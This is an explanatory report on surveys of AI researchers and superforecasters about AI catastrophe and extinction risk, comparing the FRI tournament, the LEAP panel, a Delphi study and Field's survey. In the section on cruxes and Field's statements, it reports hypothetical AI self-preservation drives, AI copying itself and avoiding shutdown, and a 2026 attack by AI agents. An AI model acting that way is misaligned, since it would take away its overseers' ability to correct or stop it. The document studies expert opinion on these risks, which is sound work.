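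After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. They read, discussed and questioned each other's views, and the typical sceptic spent about 80 hours on the project. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the worried group put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. This gap is much wider than the tournament's, partly because the institute picked people from opposite ends of the debate. But after such long discussion, it is unlikely that they disagreed just because they hadn't heard each other's arguments.

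Superforecasters' skill at forecasting does not prove that their extinction estimates are right. In the tournament, people with higher reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted other participants' answers, did give lower estimates of extinction. The best-scoring fifth of superforecasters gave 0.088% by 2100, and the best-scoring fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people, gave 0.24%. But superforecasters scored higher than the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers. They were no better at predicting the experts' answers. Many superforecasters know each other and have discussed forecasts for years, so their scores may partly reflect familiarity with each other's views.

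The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. It also found no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk, so accuracy on these questions doesn't settle the disagreement.

The experts' forecasts are also open to doubt because about half of the experts dropped out of the tournament, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Experts willing to spend months discussing catastrophic risks may have been more worried than their colleagues to begin with, and a median from 30 people can change considerably if a few of them leave.

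Some forecasters with good records give much higher estimates than the tournament's 0.4%. Samotsvety Forecasting, a group that publishes its track record, asked 11 of its members how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070. Their combined answer was 38%, and individual answers ranged from 4% to 98%. Five of the 11 had not been heavily involved in effective altruism before joining, and their combined answer was 23%. However, existential catastrophe is a broader category than extinction, which the tournament asked about, and people who already worried about AI may have been more likely to join such a group.

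The disagreement also affected participants' priorities less than one would expect from the numbers. The institute asked how they would divide an extra 10,000 dollars, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different global dangers. Both groups gave AI the largest share. Asked after the tournament how they would divide 50 billion dollars in a world that spent nothing on these dangers, superforecasters put nuclear war first and AI second. They apparently thought that nuclear war deserved more money overall, but that in 2022 an additional dollar would do more good on AI.

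### The LEAP panel

The tournament took place before the release of ChatGPT and had few AI experts. LEAP, which the institute started in June 2025, has far more. By November 2025 its panel had 339 experts: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 in the AI industry and 68 economists. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Murphy and Rosenberg's co-authors include Philip Tetlock, who made superforecasters famous, and Narayanan, who thinks AI is a normal technology, so the project doesn't represent only one side of the argument.

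The institute looked for experts whom a government would be likely to consult, such as frequently cited scientists, staff who worked on leading AI models, and researchers at policy institutes. It also invited people from Time magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI, and let invitees recommend colleagues. Of the 4,013 people on its four main lists, 280 (7%) had completed at least one survey. The share was 11% for policy and 3.5% for industry. Murphy and colleagues report that their main conclusions don't change when they give more weight to answers from underrepresented groups. But they can reweight only by characteristics they can observe, so they wouldn't detect it if worried economists were keener to join than calm ones.

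LEAP has several advantages over an ordinary survey. The same people answer repeatedly, so a change in the results is less likely to come from a change in who replied. They also spend longer on their answers. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90. Each question comes with criteria, set in advance, for what would count as a yes. The institute bases part of people's pay on accuracy, using a rule under which an honest answer earns the most on average.

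That payment is a good incentive on questions about next year but a weak one on questions about 2100. So on the most extreme risks, LEAP's panelists are giving considered opinions, much like ESPAI's respondents, though with clearer definitions and more time.

Experts and superforecasters gave similar answers to most questions about AI's progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the same for the fourth wave, with experts usually expecting more progress when the groups did differ. These similar forecasts make it harder to attribute a large disagreement about danger to superforecasters not noticing how fast AI is improving.

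### The ninth wave

The ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, was about serious harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports how likely respondents thought it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median probability was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

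On this question, the superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than the experts. Both groups thought that if such an event happens, there is an even chance it will happen by 2035. They most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure, such as power grids, or from cyberattacks. The next most common answer was military systems that use AI, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

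The threshold is low enough for past accidents to be a useful guide. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 Max airliners crashed after automated software repeatedly pushed their noses down, killing 346 people. Few people would call that software AI, but the crashes show that faulty automation can kill far more than 50 people. As companies put AI in charge of more machinery, a forecaster can expect something similar within 25 years without assuming superintelligence. The public's lower figure is a little surprising, given how many people tell pollsters that AI might destroy humanity, but the public may hear less about infrastructure failures than about hostile robots.

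The institute also asked panelists to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, again defined as AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years, under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

| Experts' median chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
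|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk from rapid progress. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. The comparison doesn't show that speed alone causes the extra risk, because the rapid scenario combines much more powerful AI with less time to prepare for it. In their written reasons, both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt.

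Experts put the chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100 at 15% if progress is rapid. The typical expert attributed about two thirds of that danger to AI, compared with about 30% if progress is slow. Some argued that AI will soon play a part in almost everything, so it is hard to imagine a future war or epidemic that doesn't involve it. The two-thirds figure therefore depends partly on what experts count as caused by AI. If a government uses AI to plan a nuclear war that it would have started anyway, one expert may attribute the deaths to AI and another may not.

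#### Where the two groups part

The text of the institute's summary gives the experts' medians for the catastrophe question but not the superforecasters'. The best available test of whether the groups still disagree about the worst cases therefore combines LEAP with the tournament. All figures below are for events by 2050.

| Event caused by AI | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
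|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage (LEAP, 2026) | 70% | 62% | 0.9 |
| Death of more than 10% of humanity (tournament, 2022) | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
| Extinction (tournament, 2022) | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |

The relative gap grows with the size of the disaster, while the gap in percentage points shrinks from eight to about four to about one. The ratio matters more for rare disasters because expected deaths are proportional to the probability. A four-point gap is a large disagreement when it reflects a sevenfold difference in the chance of losing 800 million people.

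The comparison is weakened because the first row comes from different people four years later. Superforecasters may have become much more worried since 2022, and the expert group has changed too, since LEAP's includes economists and policy researchers. LEAP's experts gave between 2% and 10% for a catastrophe by 2100, depending on the speed of progress. Their overall estimate should lie between those figures if a moderate future is neither safer than the slow one nor more dangerous than the rapid one. In 2022 the superforecasters gave 2.13% and the AI experts 12%, so the newer experts fall between the two older groups. The gap may have narrowed, but confirming that would require the superforecasters' current answers.

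A forecaster can consistently expect an accident and doubt a catastrophe. Some LEAP panelists predicted that smaller disasters would warn governments and lead them to impose safeguards before anything killed a tenth of humanity. If so, an early accident could make the worst outcomes less likely. Someone who thinks a dangerous AI system would behave well until nobody could stop it would find this less reassuring, because such a system would give no warning while it could still be stopped.

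Experts and superforecasters also gave similar answers to other questions about less extreme events in the ninth wave. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Both also expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay close to today's two until 2040, although experts gave a roughly 25% chance that it would reach four or more if AI progresses rapidly.

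One of the ninth wave's questions, on cybercrime losses, will soon have a result. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses in 2025. For 2026, experts expected $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2031, they expected $46 billion and $70 billion. The results will help show who understands AI-driven fraud, but they will help little in deciding whether the probability of extinction is closer to 0.4% or 3%.

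### Comparing LEAP with the Delphi panel

The 2026 Delphi study of 272 experts and LEAP may be closer on the next few years than they first appear. The Delphi panel put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between late 2025 and late 2030 at 21.5%, with a margin of error from 16.9% to 26.4%. LEAP gives no figure for exactly the same period. Its experts gave a 62% chance of a major event by 2050, and about a one in four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of 16%. The superforecasters gave a 70% chance of a major event by 2050, which implies about 18% by the same calculation.

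The institute's wording leaves some doubt about whether the one in four applies only if the event happens. If the one in four is unconditional, the estimate for 2031 is 25% rather than 16%. But a 50% chance of the event by 2035, multiplied by 62%, gives 31% by that year. An estimate of 25% by 2031 would leave only six percentage points for the next four years, so 16% is more plausible.

LEAP's figure of 16% is lower than the Delphi panel's 21.5%, but it should be considerably higher if both panels had the same beliefs and understood the questions in the same way. LEAP's threshold is far easier to reach. A cyberattack that kills 60 people counts for LEAP, while the Delphi study's level for physical harm starts at a million deaths. Their financial thresholds are about the same. The Delphi figure also covers only one of 24 kinds of risk, whereas LEAP's covers all of them.

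The Delphi study counts some harms that LEAP doesn't, which partly explains the difference. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* also treats civilisation-scale damage that nobody can put a price on, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy, as catastrophic. The Delphi experts could also count harm that builds up from thousands of small incidents, while LEAP asked about an event.

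The two panels' estimates also differ in whether they allow for new safeguards. The Delphi figure assumes no new measures against AI's risks. With such measures it falls to 12%, below LEAP's 16%. LEAP's panelists could take new safeguards into account, and half of them saw at least a 50% chance that a major government would restrict an AI release by 2030.

The figures also differ in how they were calculated, since the 21.5% is a mean and LEAP's figures are medians. In ESPAI, the mean was about three times the median on one question about extinction. If the Delphi answers were similarly skewed, a typical expert on that panel might have said 10% or less. Multiplying two LEAP medians also doesn't necessarily give the median expert's own estimate. Suppose three experts give the event by 2050 a chance of 90%, 62% and 20%, and put the share of that risk before 2031 at 10%, 25% and 60%. The medians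 multiply to 15.5%, but multiplying each expert's two answers gives 9%, 15.5% and 12%, with a median of 12%.

The format of the Delphi question may matter most. An expert with no idea how to divide her 100 points among the five levels of harm might give each level 20, which is close to 21.5%. People tend to spread their points across whatever options a survey offers, so the number of options can influence the result. If the scale had split the lowest level into three and left the highest alone, the estimated chance of catastrophe would probably have been lower. This could also help explain why even the least dangerous of the 24 risks came out above 5%.

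LEAP's 16% is the better guide to the chance of a serious AI accident by about 2031, because the panel considered a defined event and could answer close to zero without leaving most of a scale unused. The Delphi figures are more useful for comparing risks, because respondents rated all 24 using the same five options.

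## Which beliefs divide the specialists

Specialists disagree about the danger even when they answer the same question under the same definitions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that the persuasion tournament hardly brought them closer. Some researchers have therefore looked for cruxes, the beliefs that would change a person's view of the risk if that person revised them.

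### Whether AGI is coming

Anyone who thinks AGI is impossible has little reason to fear losing control to it. In the London survey, 51% of researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% took neither side. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Hype was the main worry for 2% of those who thought AGI inevitable and 10% of those who didn't.

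The fivefold difference suggests that few people have this worry unless they expect AGI. But about 95% of those who expected AGI named something else, so the expectation alone doesn't produce the worry. People who expected AGI were also much more likely to want developers to build AI as quickly as possible.

The question didn't define AGI, and "inevitable" covers both people who expect it in three years and people who expect it in three centuries. The 51% doesn't conflict with the AAAI respondents' doubts about scaling, since researchers can expect AGI to come from other methods.

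### Whether an AI system would resist correction

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people about the beliefs behind their views of AI's dangers. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% replied. Most had published papers at NeurIPS, but he also emailed about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded his work.

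Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field based the statements on objections that AI experts had raised in 42 earlier interviews. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers (average) | Academics (average) | Industry (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
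| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
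| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers were only slightly more likely than the others to expect AI systems to have a drive for self-preservation, but they were far more doubtful that people could always turn off a misbehaving system. So the groups may disagree more about whether an advanced system would succeed in resisting correction than about whether it would try. This reading is tentative because the safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which means they probably come from only seven people.

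Field concludes that experts cluster into two viewpoints. Some see AI as a controllable tool that has no goals of its own and that they can switch off. Others see it as an uncontrollable agent that will try to preserve itself. But his analysis links statements rather than sorting people into groups, and it counts two statements as linked if their correlation is at least 0.25. At that level, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other, so many people could hold mixed views. The share of respondents who agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and the share who agreed that researchers should be concerned about them add up to 120%, so at least 20% must have agreed with both.

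The 77% agreed with a statement that is easy to accept. Even a researcher who thinks AI will always be a tool can agree with it because she fears how terrorists might use it. Respondents also disagreed about the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One named the belief that AI will eventually destroy humans, and another named the belief that this is impossible.

#### Does unfamiliarity make people sceptical?

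Field also asked about concepts from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, the idea that staying switched on and gaining resources would help a system with almost any goal. Only 21% knew the concept well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. (The paper's abstract wrongly says that only 21% had heard of it.)

Respondents who knew AI safety concepts were more worried. One such concept is scalable oversight, which means ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents familiar with it, 15% thought we could always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it.

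A correlation can't show that unfamiliarity causes scepticism, because people who think the danger is nonsense have little reason to read about it. Safety researchers also distort the comparison, since they know the vocabulary and many chose their field because they were worried. The familiar group had about 26 members, and about four of them thought we could always turn AI off. If the group included all seven safety researchers, whose low average means none of them agreed, the share among the remaining 19 would be about 21%. That is still well below 41%, but it depends on the answers of four people.

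Specialists can also accept an idea without being familiar with the term for it. 51% expected drives for self-preservation, but only 37% knew more than the name of instrumental convergence, so at least 14% accepted something close to the idea while knowing at most its name.

Field's survey included a small experiment that comes closer to testing the cause. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts: Russell's summary of the problem, a warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a news article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Respondents then rated the statements again. They became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment could have detected only a large effect, because it split 87 people among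 four texts and they read for less than five minutes.

### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a 2023 Forecasting Research Institute project that gave sceptics much more time with the arguments. The project brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify the evidence that would change their minds.

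The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the persuasion tournament. The 11 concerned participants were safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended most of them. The two groups debated online from April to May 2023. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarise the other's view.

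In this project, an existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below one million, or world output below a trillion dollars a year, for at least a million years. As in the tournament, permanent control by machines would not count.

| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
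| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median rose while their mean fell, so they didn't clearly move in either direction. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of the six attributed this to how governments and the public were responding to AI after the release of GPT-4, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments.

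Both groups could summarise the other side's case well at the end, so ignorance of the arguments doesn't explain why these sceptics remained sceptical. This is better evidence against Field's explanation than his own experiment, although most of these sceptics were professional generalists rather than AI researchers. Sticking to a view is also common in other adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated.

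The definition of an existential catastrophe doesn't explain the gap either. When asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the concerned group gave a median of 32% and the sceptics 1%. The ratio is much smaller than for an existential catastrophe, which suggests that the sceptics put some weight on how hard it would be to kill everyone, but it is still more than thirty to one.

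#### The best cruxes

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the institute turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all about events by 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how they would rate the long-run danger if it happened. A good crux has to be both informative and reasonably likely. A robot army conquering France would change sceptics' minds, but it is a poor crux because hardly anyone expects it to happen by 2030.

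The table gives median answers. The last two columns show each group's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe if the event happens and if it doesn't.

| Event by 2030 | Chance (concerned) | Chance (sceptics) | Danger if yes / no (concerned) | Danger if yes / no (sceptics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.10% |
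| Respected alignment researchers change their views | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Superforecasters change their views | 30% | 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Major powers declare war | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Government requires tests before AI models are deployed | 80% | 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

The first question narrowed the disagreement most. It was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find that AI can replicate on its own, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Knowing the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to an expected 21.5, or by about 5%. The effect is small partly because the sceptics thought a positive finding very unlikely. Even after such a finding, their median would rise tenfold to only 1%, while the concerned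 group's would be 25%.

Both groups gave a lot of weight to whether people they trust would change their minds. This is sensible if those people would do so only in response to strong evidence, but it doesn't show what that evidence would be. A group may also respond too slowly if each member waits for the others to change their minds first.

Some popular topics of debate were poor cruxes. The typical member of either group would not change their estimate of the long-run danger after learning whether AI had lifted American economic growth above 4% a year or become a more partisan issue.

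Most of the questions resolve in 2030, so most of the evidence that participants said would change their views is still to come. The 2026 attack by OpenAI agents resembles the real-world demonstrations that sceptics wanted, but it doesn't by itself settle the first question, which requires AI that can withstand attempts to shut it down.

Even a finding that AI can "avoid shutdown" might not end the argument. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the phrase could mean renting servers from several companies and restarting copies whenever somebody deletes one, or breaking into protected computing centres, which is much harder. A sceptic could accept that AI had done the first and still see little reason to worry about extinction.

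### Whether society would react in time

Both groups thought AGI was likely by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. The typical sceptic gave a 90% chance that by then AI would outperform people in more than 95% of the economically relevant kinds of mental work, and the typical concerned participant gave 88%. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

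Some sceptics argued that AI also needs strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that many tasks would still require people. The concerned side expected machines to far exceed human ability sooner than the sceptics did. AI that does AI research could speed this up, and might compress years of progress into months. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot study of this possibility because experts still disagree about what tests of AI's research skills imply.

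The two groups' estimates were much closer when they considered the next thousand years and a broader set of bad outcomes. The outcomes were AI causing extinction, AI with the wrong goals halving the population, and AI causing human well-being to fall below 4 out of 10. The median chance of at least one of them was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics. The institute changed both the period and the list of outcomes at once, so the longer period explains only part of the agreement. Still, sceptics who give a 30% chance to something this bad do think AI is dangerous, but they think the danger is further off, which would give society longer to respond.

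The sceptics' forecasts of government action were mixed. They thought it far less likely than the concerned group did that a government would, by 2030, require AI models to be tested before deployment (10% against 80%), but they were more hopeful on another question about AI regulation (50% against 36%). The testing requirement did not change either group's median. The concerned group's median was 18% with the other regulation and 28% without it, so these participants thought society's reaction had some relevance.

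The groups therefore seem to disagree more about how good society's response must be than about whether there will be one. Imperfect rules and ordinary testing give people many chances to correct mistakes if AI becomes dangerous slowly, but a law that takes three years to pass will come too late if the danger develops within months.

### Who has to prove the case

The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, so they would want strong evidence that AI will be an exception. The concerned group started from what happened to other species, since humans drove large mammals to extinction on most continents after arriving there. They would want strong evidence that humanity will avoid a similar fate.

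Sceptics also thought that many separate things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, whereas the concerned group thought that many would have to go right for it to survive. Suppose there are five safeguards, each with a 90% chance of working, and they fail independently. If any one of them is enough to save humanity, the chance of disaster is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. If humanity needs all five, the chance is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Two people who agree on how reliable each safeguard is can therefore give estimates that differ by a factor of about 40,000 because they disagree about how many safeguards are needed.

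Real safeguards would probably not fail independently, because a company in a hurry may neglect several at once. If they always failed together, the chance of disaster would be 10% on either view. So the extreme estimates on both sides depend partly on assuming that safeguards fail independently.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about which side has the burden of proof. One said that the concerned side needs complicated arguments because it is predicting a break with history, whereas a sceptic can simply point out that nothing like this has happened before. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that the concerned side's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records strongly suggests its argument is too weak. That failure is weaker evidence than it looks, because superforecasters' records are very limited evidence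 of how well they judge unprecedented events.

No event by 2030 can settle where the burden of proof lies. *Why They Disagree*, a study of AI risk debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, classifies the disputed premises as definitional, factual, causal or moral. The institute's cruxes were nearly all factual, which may be another reason they explained so little of the gap.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes that policymakers ask separately how strong the evidence is that a risk will occur and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Suppose an expert assigns 5% to the evidence for a catastrophe and 60% to the evidence against it. The other 35% is uncommitted, so her probability lies between 5% and 40%. A sceptic who answers 5% and a worried colleague who answers 40% may agree about all the evidence and differ only in how they treat the uncommitted 35%.

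Where the burden of proof lies may also matter less for policy than for probability estimates. Several of the sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high. One wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance.

### What researchers think their colleagues believe

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, to test whether they know what their peers think. This matters if people would change their minds when their peers do. In May and June 2022, respondents gave their own opinions on controversial issues and predicted how everyone else would answer.

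Respondents were split almost exactly in half over the importance of AGI and over whether language models understand language. They also greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues thought that scaling up existing methods could solve real-world problems, and underestimated how many valued linguistic structure and work with other disciplines.

Researchers therefore disagree with some opinions that are less common than they think. A researcher who doubts that scaling is enough may think she is in a minority when many colleagues share her doubts. This is probably because bold claims about scaling get more attention than doubts about them, though the survey's comparison of answers and predictions can't show this. The survey also took place before the release of ChatGPT, so researchers may misjudge different opinions today.

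### Closeness and certainty

The idea that people closest to a technology are less certain about it than those one step away comes from *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998), which draws on research into technologies such as missile guidance. The people who produce the knowledge see its weak points, while those one step away, such as managers, mostly see the results. Outsiders are also uncertain, so the middle group forms a trough on a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology.

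O'Donovan and colleagues write that their results support this, with more uncertainty among the researchers closest to AI, but their published results don't show it. They found a wide range of worries, but researchers can disagree with each other while each is sure of their own opinion. The survey also didn't compare people who build AI systems with people one step away, since 95% of respondents said their jobs mostly or somewhat involved AI. On at least one question, researchers were less unsure than the British public. When asked whether companies should be free to train AI on public text and images, 5% of researchers answered "don't know", compared with 25% of the public.

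The other surveys don't test this well either. The institute picked the superforecasters in the adversarial collaboration because their earlier estimates were below 1%, so their answers close to zero are weak evidence that people one step away from the technology, like them, are more certain.

It is also unclear who counts as close. In Field's survey, safety researchers knew more than others about the theory of AI risk but slightly less about machine learning. An engineer who trains large models may be close to the technology but less close to research on its dangers, while the opposite may be true of a safety theorist. To test MacKenzie's idea, a pollster would have to survey people who train the largest models, people who only use them and people who do neither. The pollster would ask everyone for a range as well as a best guess, then compare the widths of the ranges across the three groups.

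## How earlier expert answers have held up

Nobody can usefully score forecasts of extinction, so experts' accuracy has to be judged from their other predictions. Specialists have also predicted when machines would match human workers, when AI would pass particular tests and how soon it would cause smaller disasters, and some of those predictions can now be checked. The results mostly show how well people judged the speed of AI progress, which is only one part of the danger.

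### The date when machines match people

In Müller and Bostrom's poll of 2012 and 2013, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of HLMI by about 2040. Every round of ESPAI has also asked respondents when they expect HLMI. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each respondent's answers, average the curves and report the year in which the average reaches 50%.

| Survey | What machines must be able to do | Year with a 50% chance | Years away at the time | Same question about all occupations |
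|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most jobs, as well as a typical person | About 2040 | About 27 | – |
| ESPAI 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 45 | After 2120 |
| ESPAI 2022 | Same | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| ESPAI 2023 | Same | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| ESPAI 2024 | Same | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

ESPAI set a much harder test, so the jump from 2040 to 2061 doesn't show that researchers lost confidence. But the harder test can't explain the whole jump, since Walsh used the easier one in 2017 and still got 2061 from AI researchers. The choice of respondents probably mattered too, because many of Müller and Bostrom's came from AGI conferences. For the same reasons, the near match between 2040 and 2042 is a coincidence rather than a return to an old opinion.

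The four ESPAI rounds are easier to compare. A forecaster who expects new evidence to bring her date forward should bring it forward now, so a careful forecaster's revisions shouldn't lean in a predictable direction. ESPAI's date has moved earlier three times in a row, by 1, 13 and 5 years. If each move were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time. This is weak evidence that researchers habitually expect progress too late, and it is weaker still because two thirds of the movement came between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared.

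The date for all occupations has also moved much closer, but at 2098 it is still 56 years later than the 2042 date for all tasks. Portfolio reports that the survey's authors are still unsure why. One possible reason, which Grace and colleagues noticed while testing the questions, is that "occupation" makes people think of physical work and "task" does not. If so, the date for tasks is largely a forecast about computer work, while the date for occupations also depends on robots.

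LEAP's answers from spring 2026 are a reason not to treat 2042 as the settled view. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, meaning AI that outperforms a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation. This is an easier target than ESPAI's, yet the median expert answer was 2050, assuming the panel agrees before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the probability would reach 50% in about 2057. The dates may be later partly because a majority of the panel has to agree.

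### Milestones that have come due

The 2023 ESPAI also asked when 39 narrower tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could get AI to do them within a year if it chose to. Respondents expected most of them within ten years. The exceptions included tasks in mathematics. Respondents gave an even chance that AI could prove theorems worthy of the top journals by 2045 and solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by 2050. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

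On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which the mathematician Klainerman (2026) cites in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* It contains 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors. The company had already credited the model with a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians will need time to judge this work, but the survey asked what a laboratory could do, so a result can count before a journal accepts it. If even a few of the checked results are good enough, the date researchers gave for publishable theorems was almost 20 years too late.

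LEAP's experts had the advantage of answering much later. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040.

They too underestimated progress in programming. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI model to solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The set had only 15 problems, so the error is less serious than it looks. A reader pointed out that earlier models had solved one problem each and three together, so GPT-5.2's five added only two to the total. The problems also change over time, so later scores could be lower.

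The panel's answers about longer programming tasks have dated almost as quickly. In spring 2026 it forecast the length of the longest tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long they take a human expert. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model.

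These misses are all in mathematics and programming, where AI is easier to train because a computer can check many answers. Progress may be slower elsewhere. In 2023 researchers expected it to be 17 years before AI could wire a new house, and there is no evidence in Brooks's scorecard that this estimate was too cautious.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted that year's progress about as accurately as those who expected HLMI later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

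### The 2022 tournament, three years on

In the persuasion tournament, specialists and superforecasters answered the same questions before ChatGPT came out, so their answers can be compared. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025. Four were about AI's performance on tests, and the table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

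| Test | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. A low probability isn't always a mistake, since someone who spreads her forecast over ten possible scores can't put much on each. Still, random errors would have led forecasters to overestimate AI on some of the tests, whereas progress was faster than expected on all four. The tests aren't fully independent, though, because better language models raise the results on all of them.

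The specialists' advantage disappeared in other fields. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the specialists more so. Specialists predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Specialists may be more inclined than superforecasters to expect progress in their own subject, which would explain why they did better on AI but worse on hydrogen.

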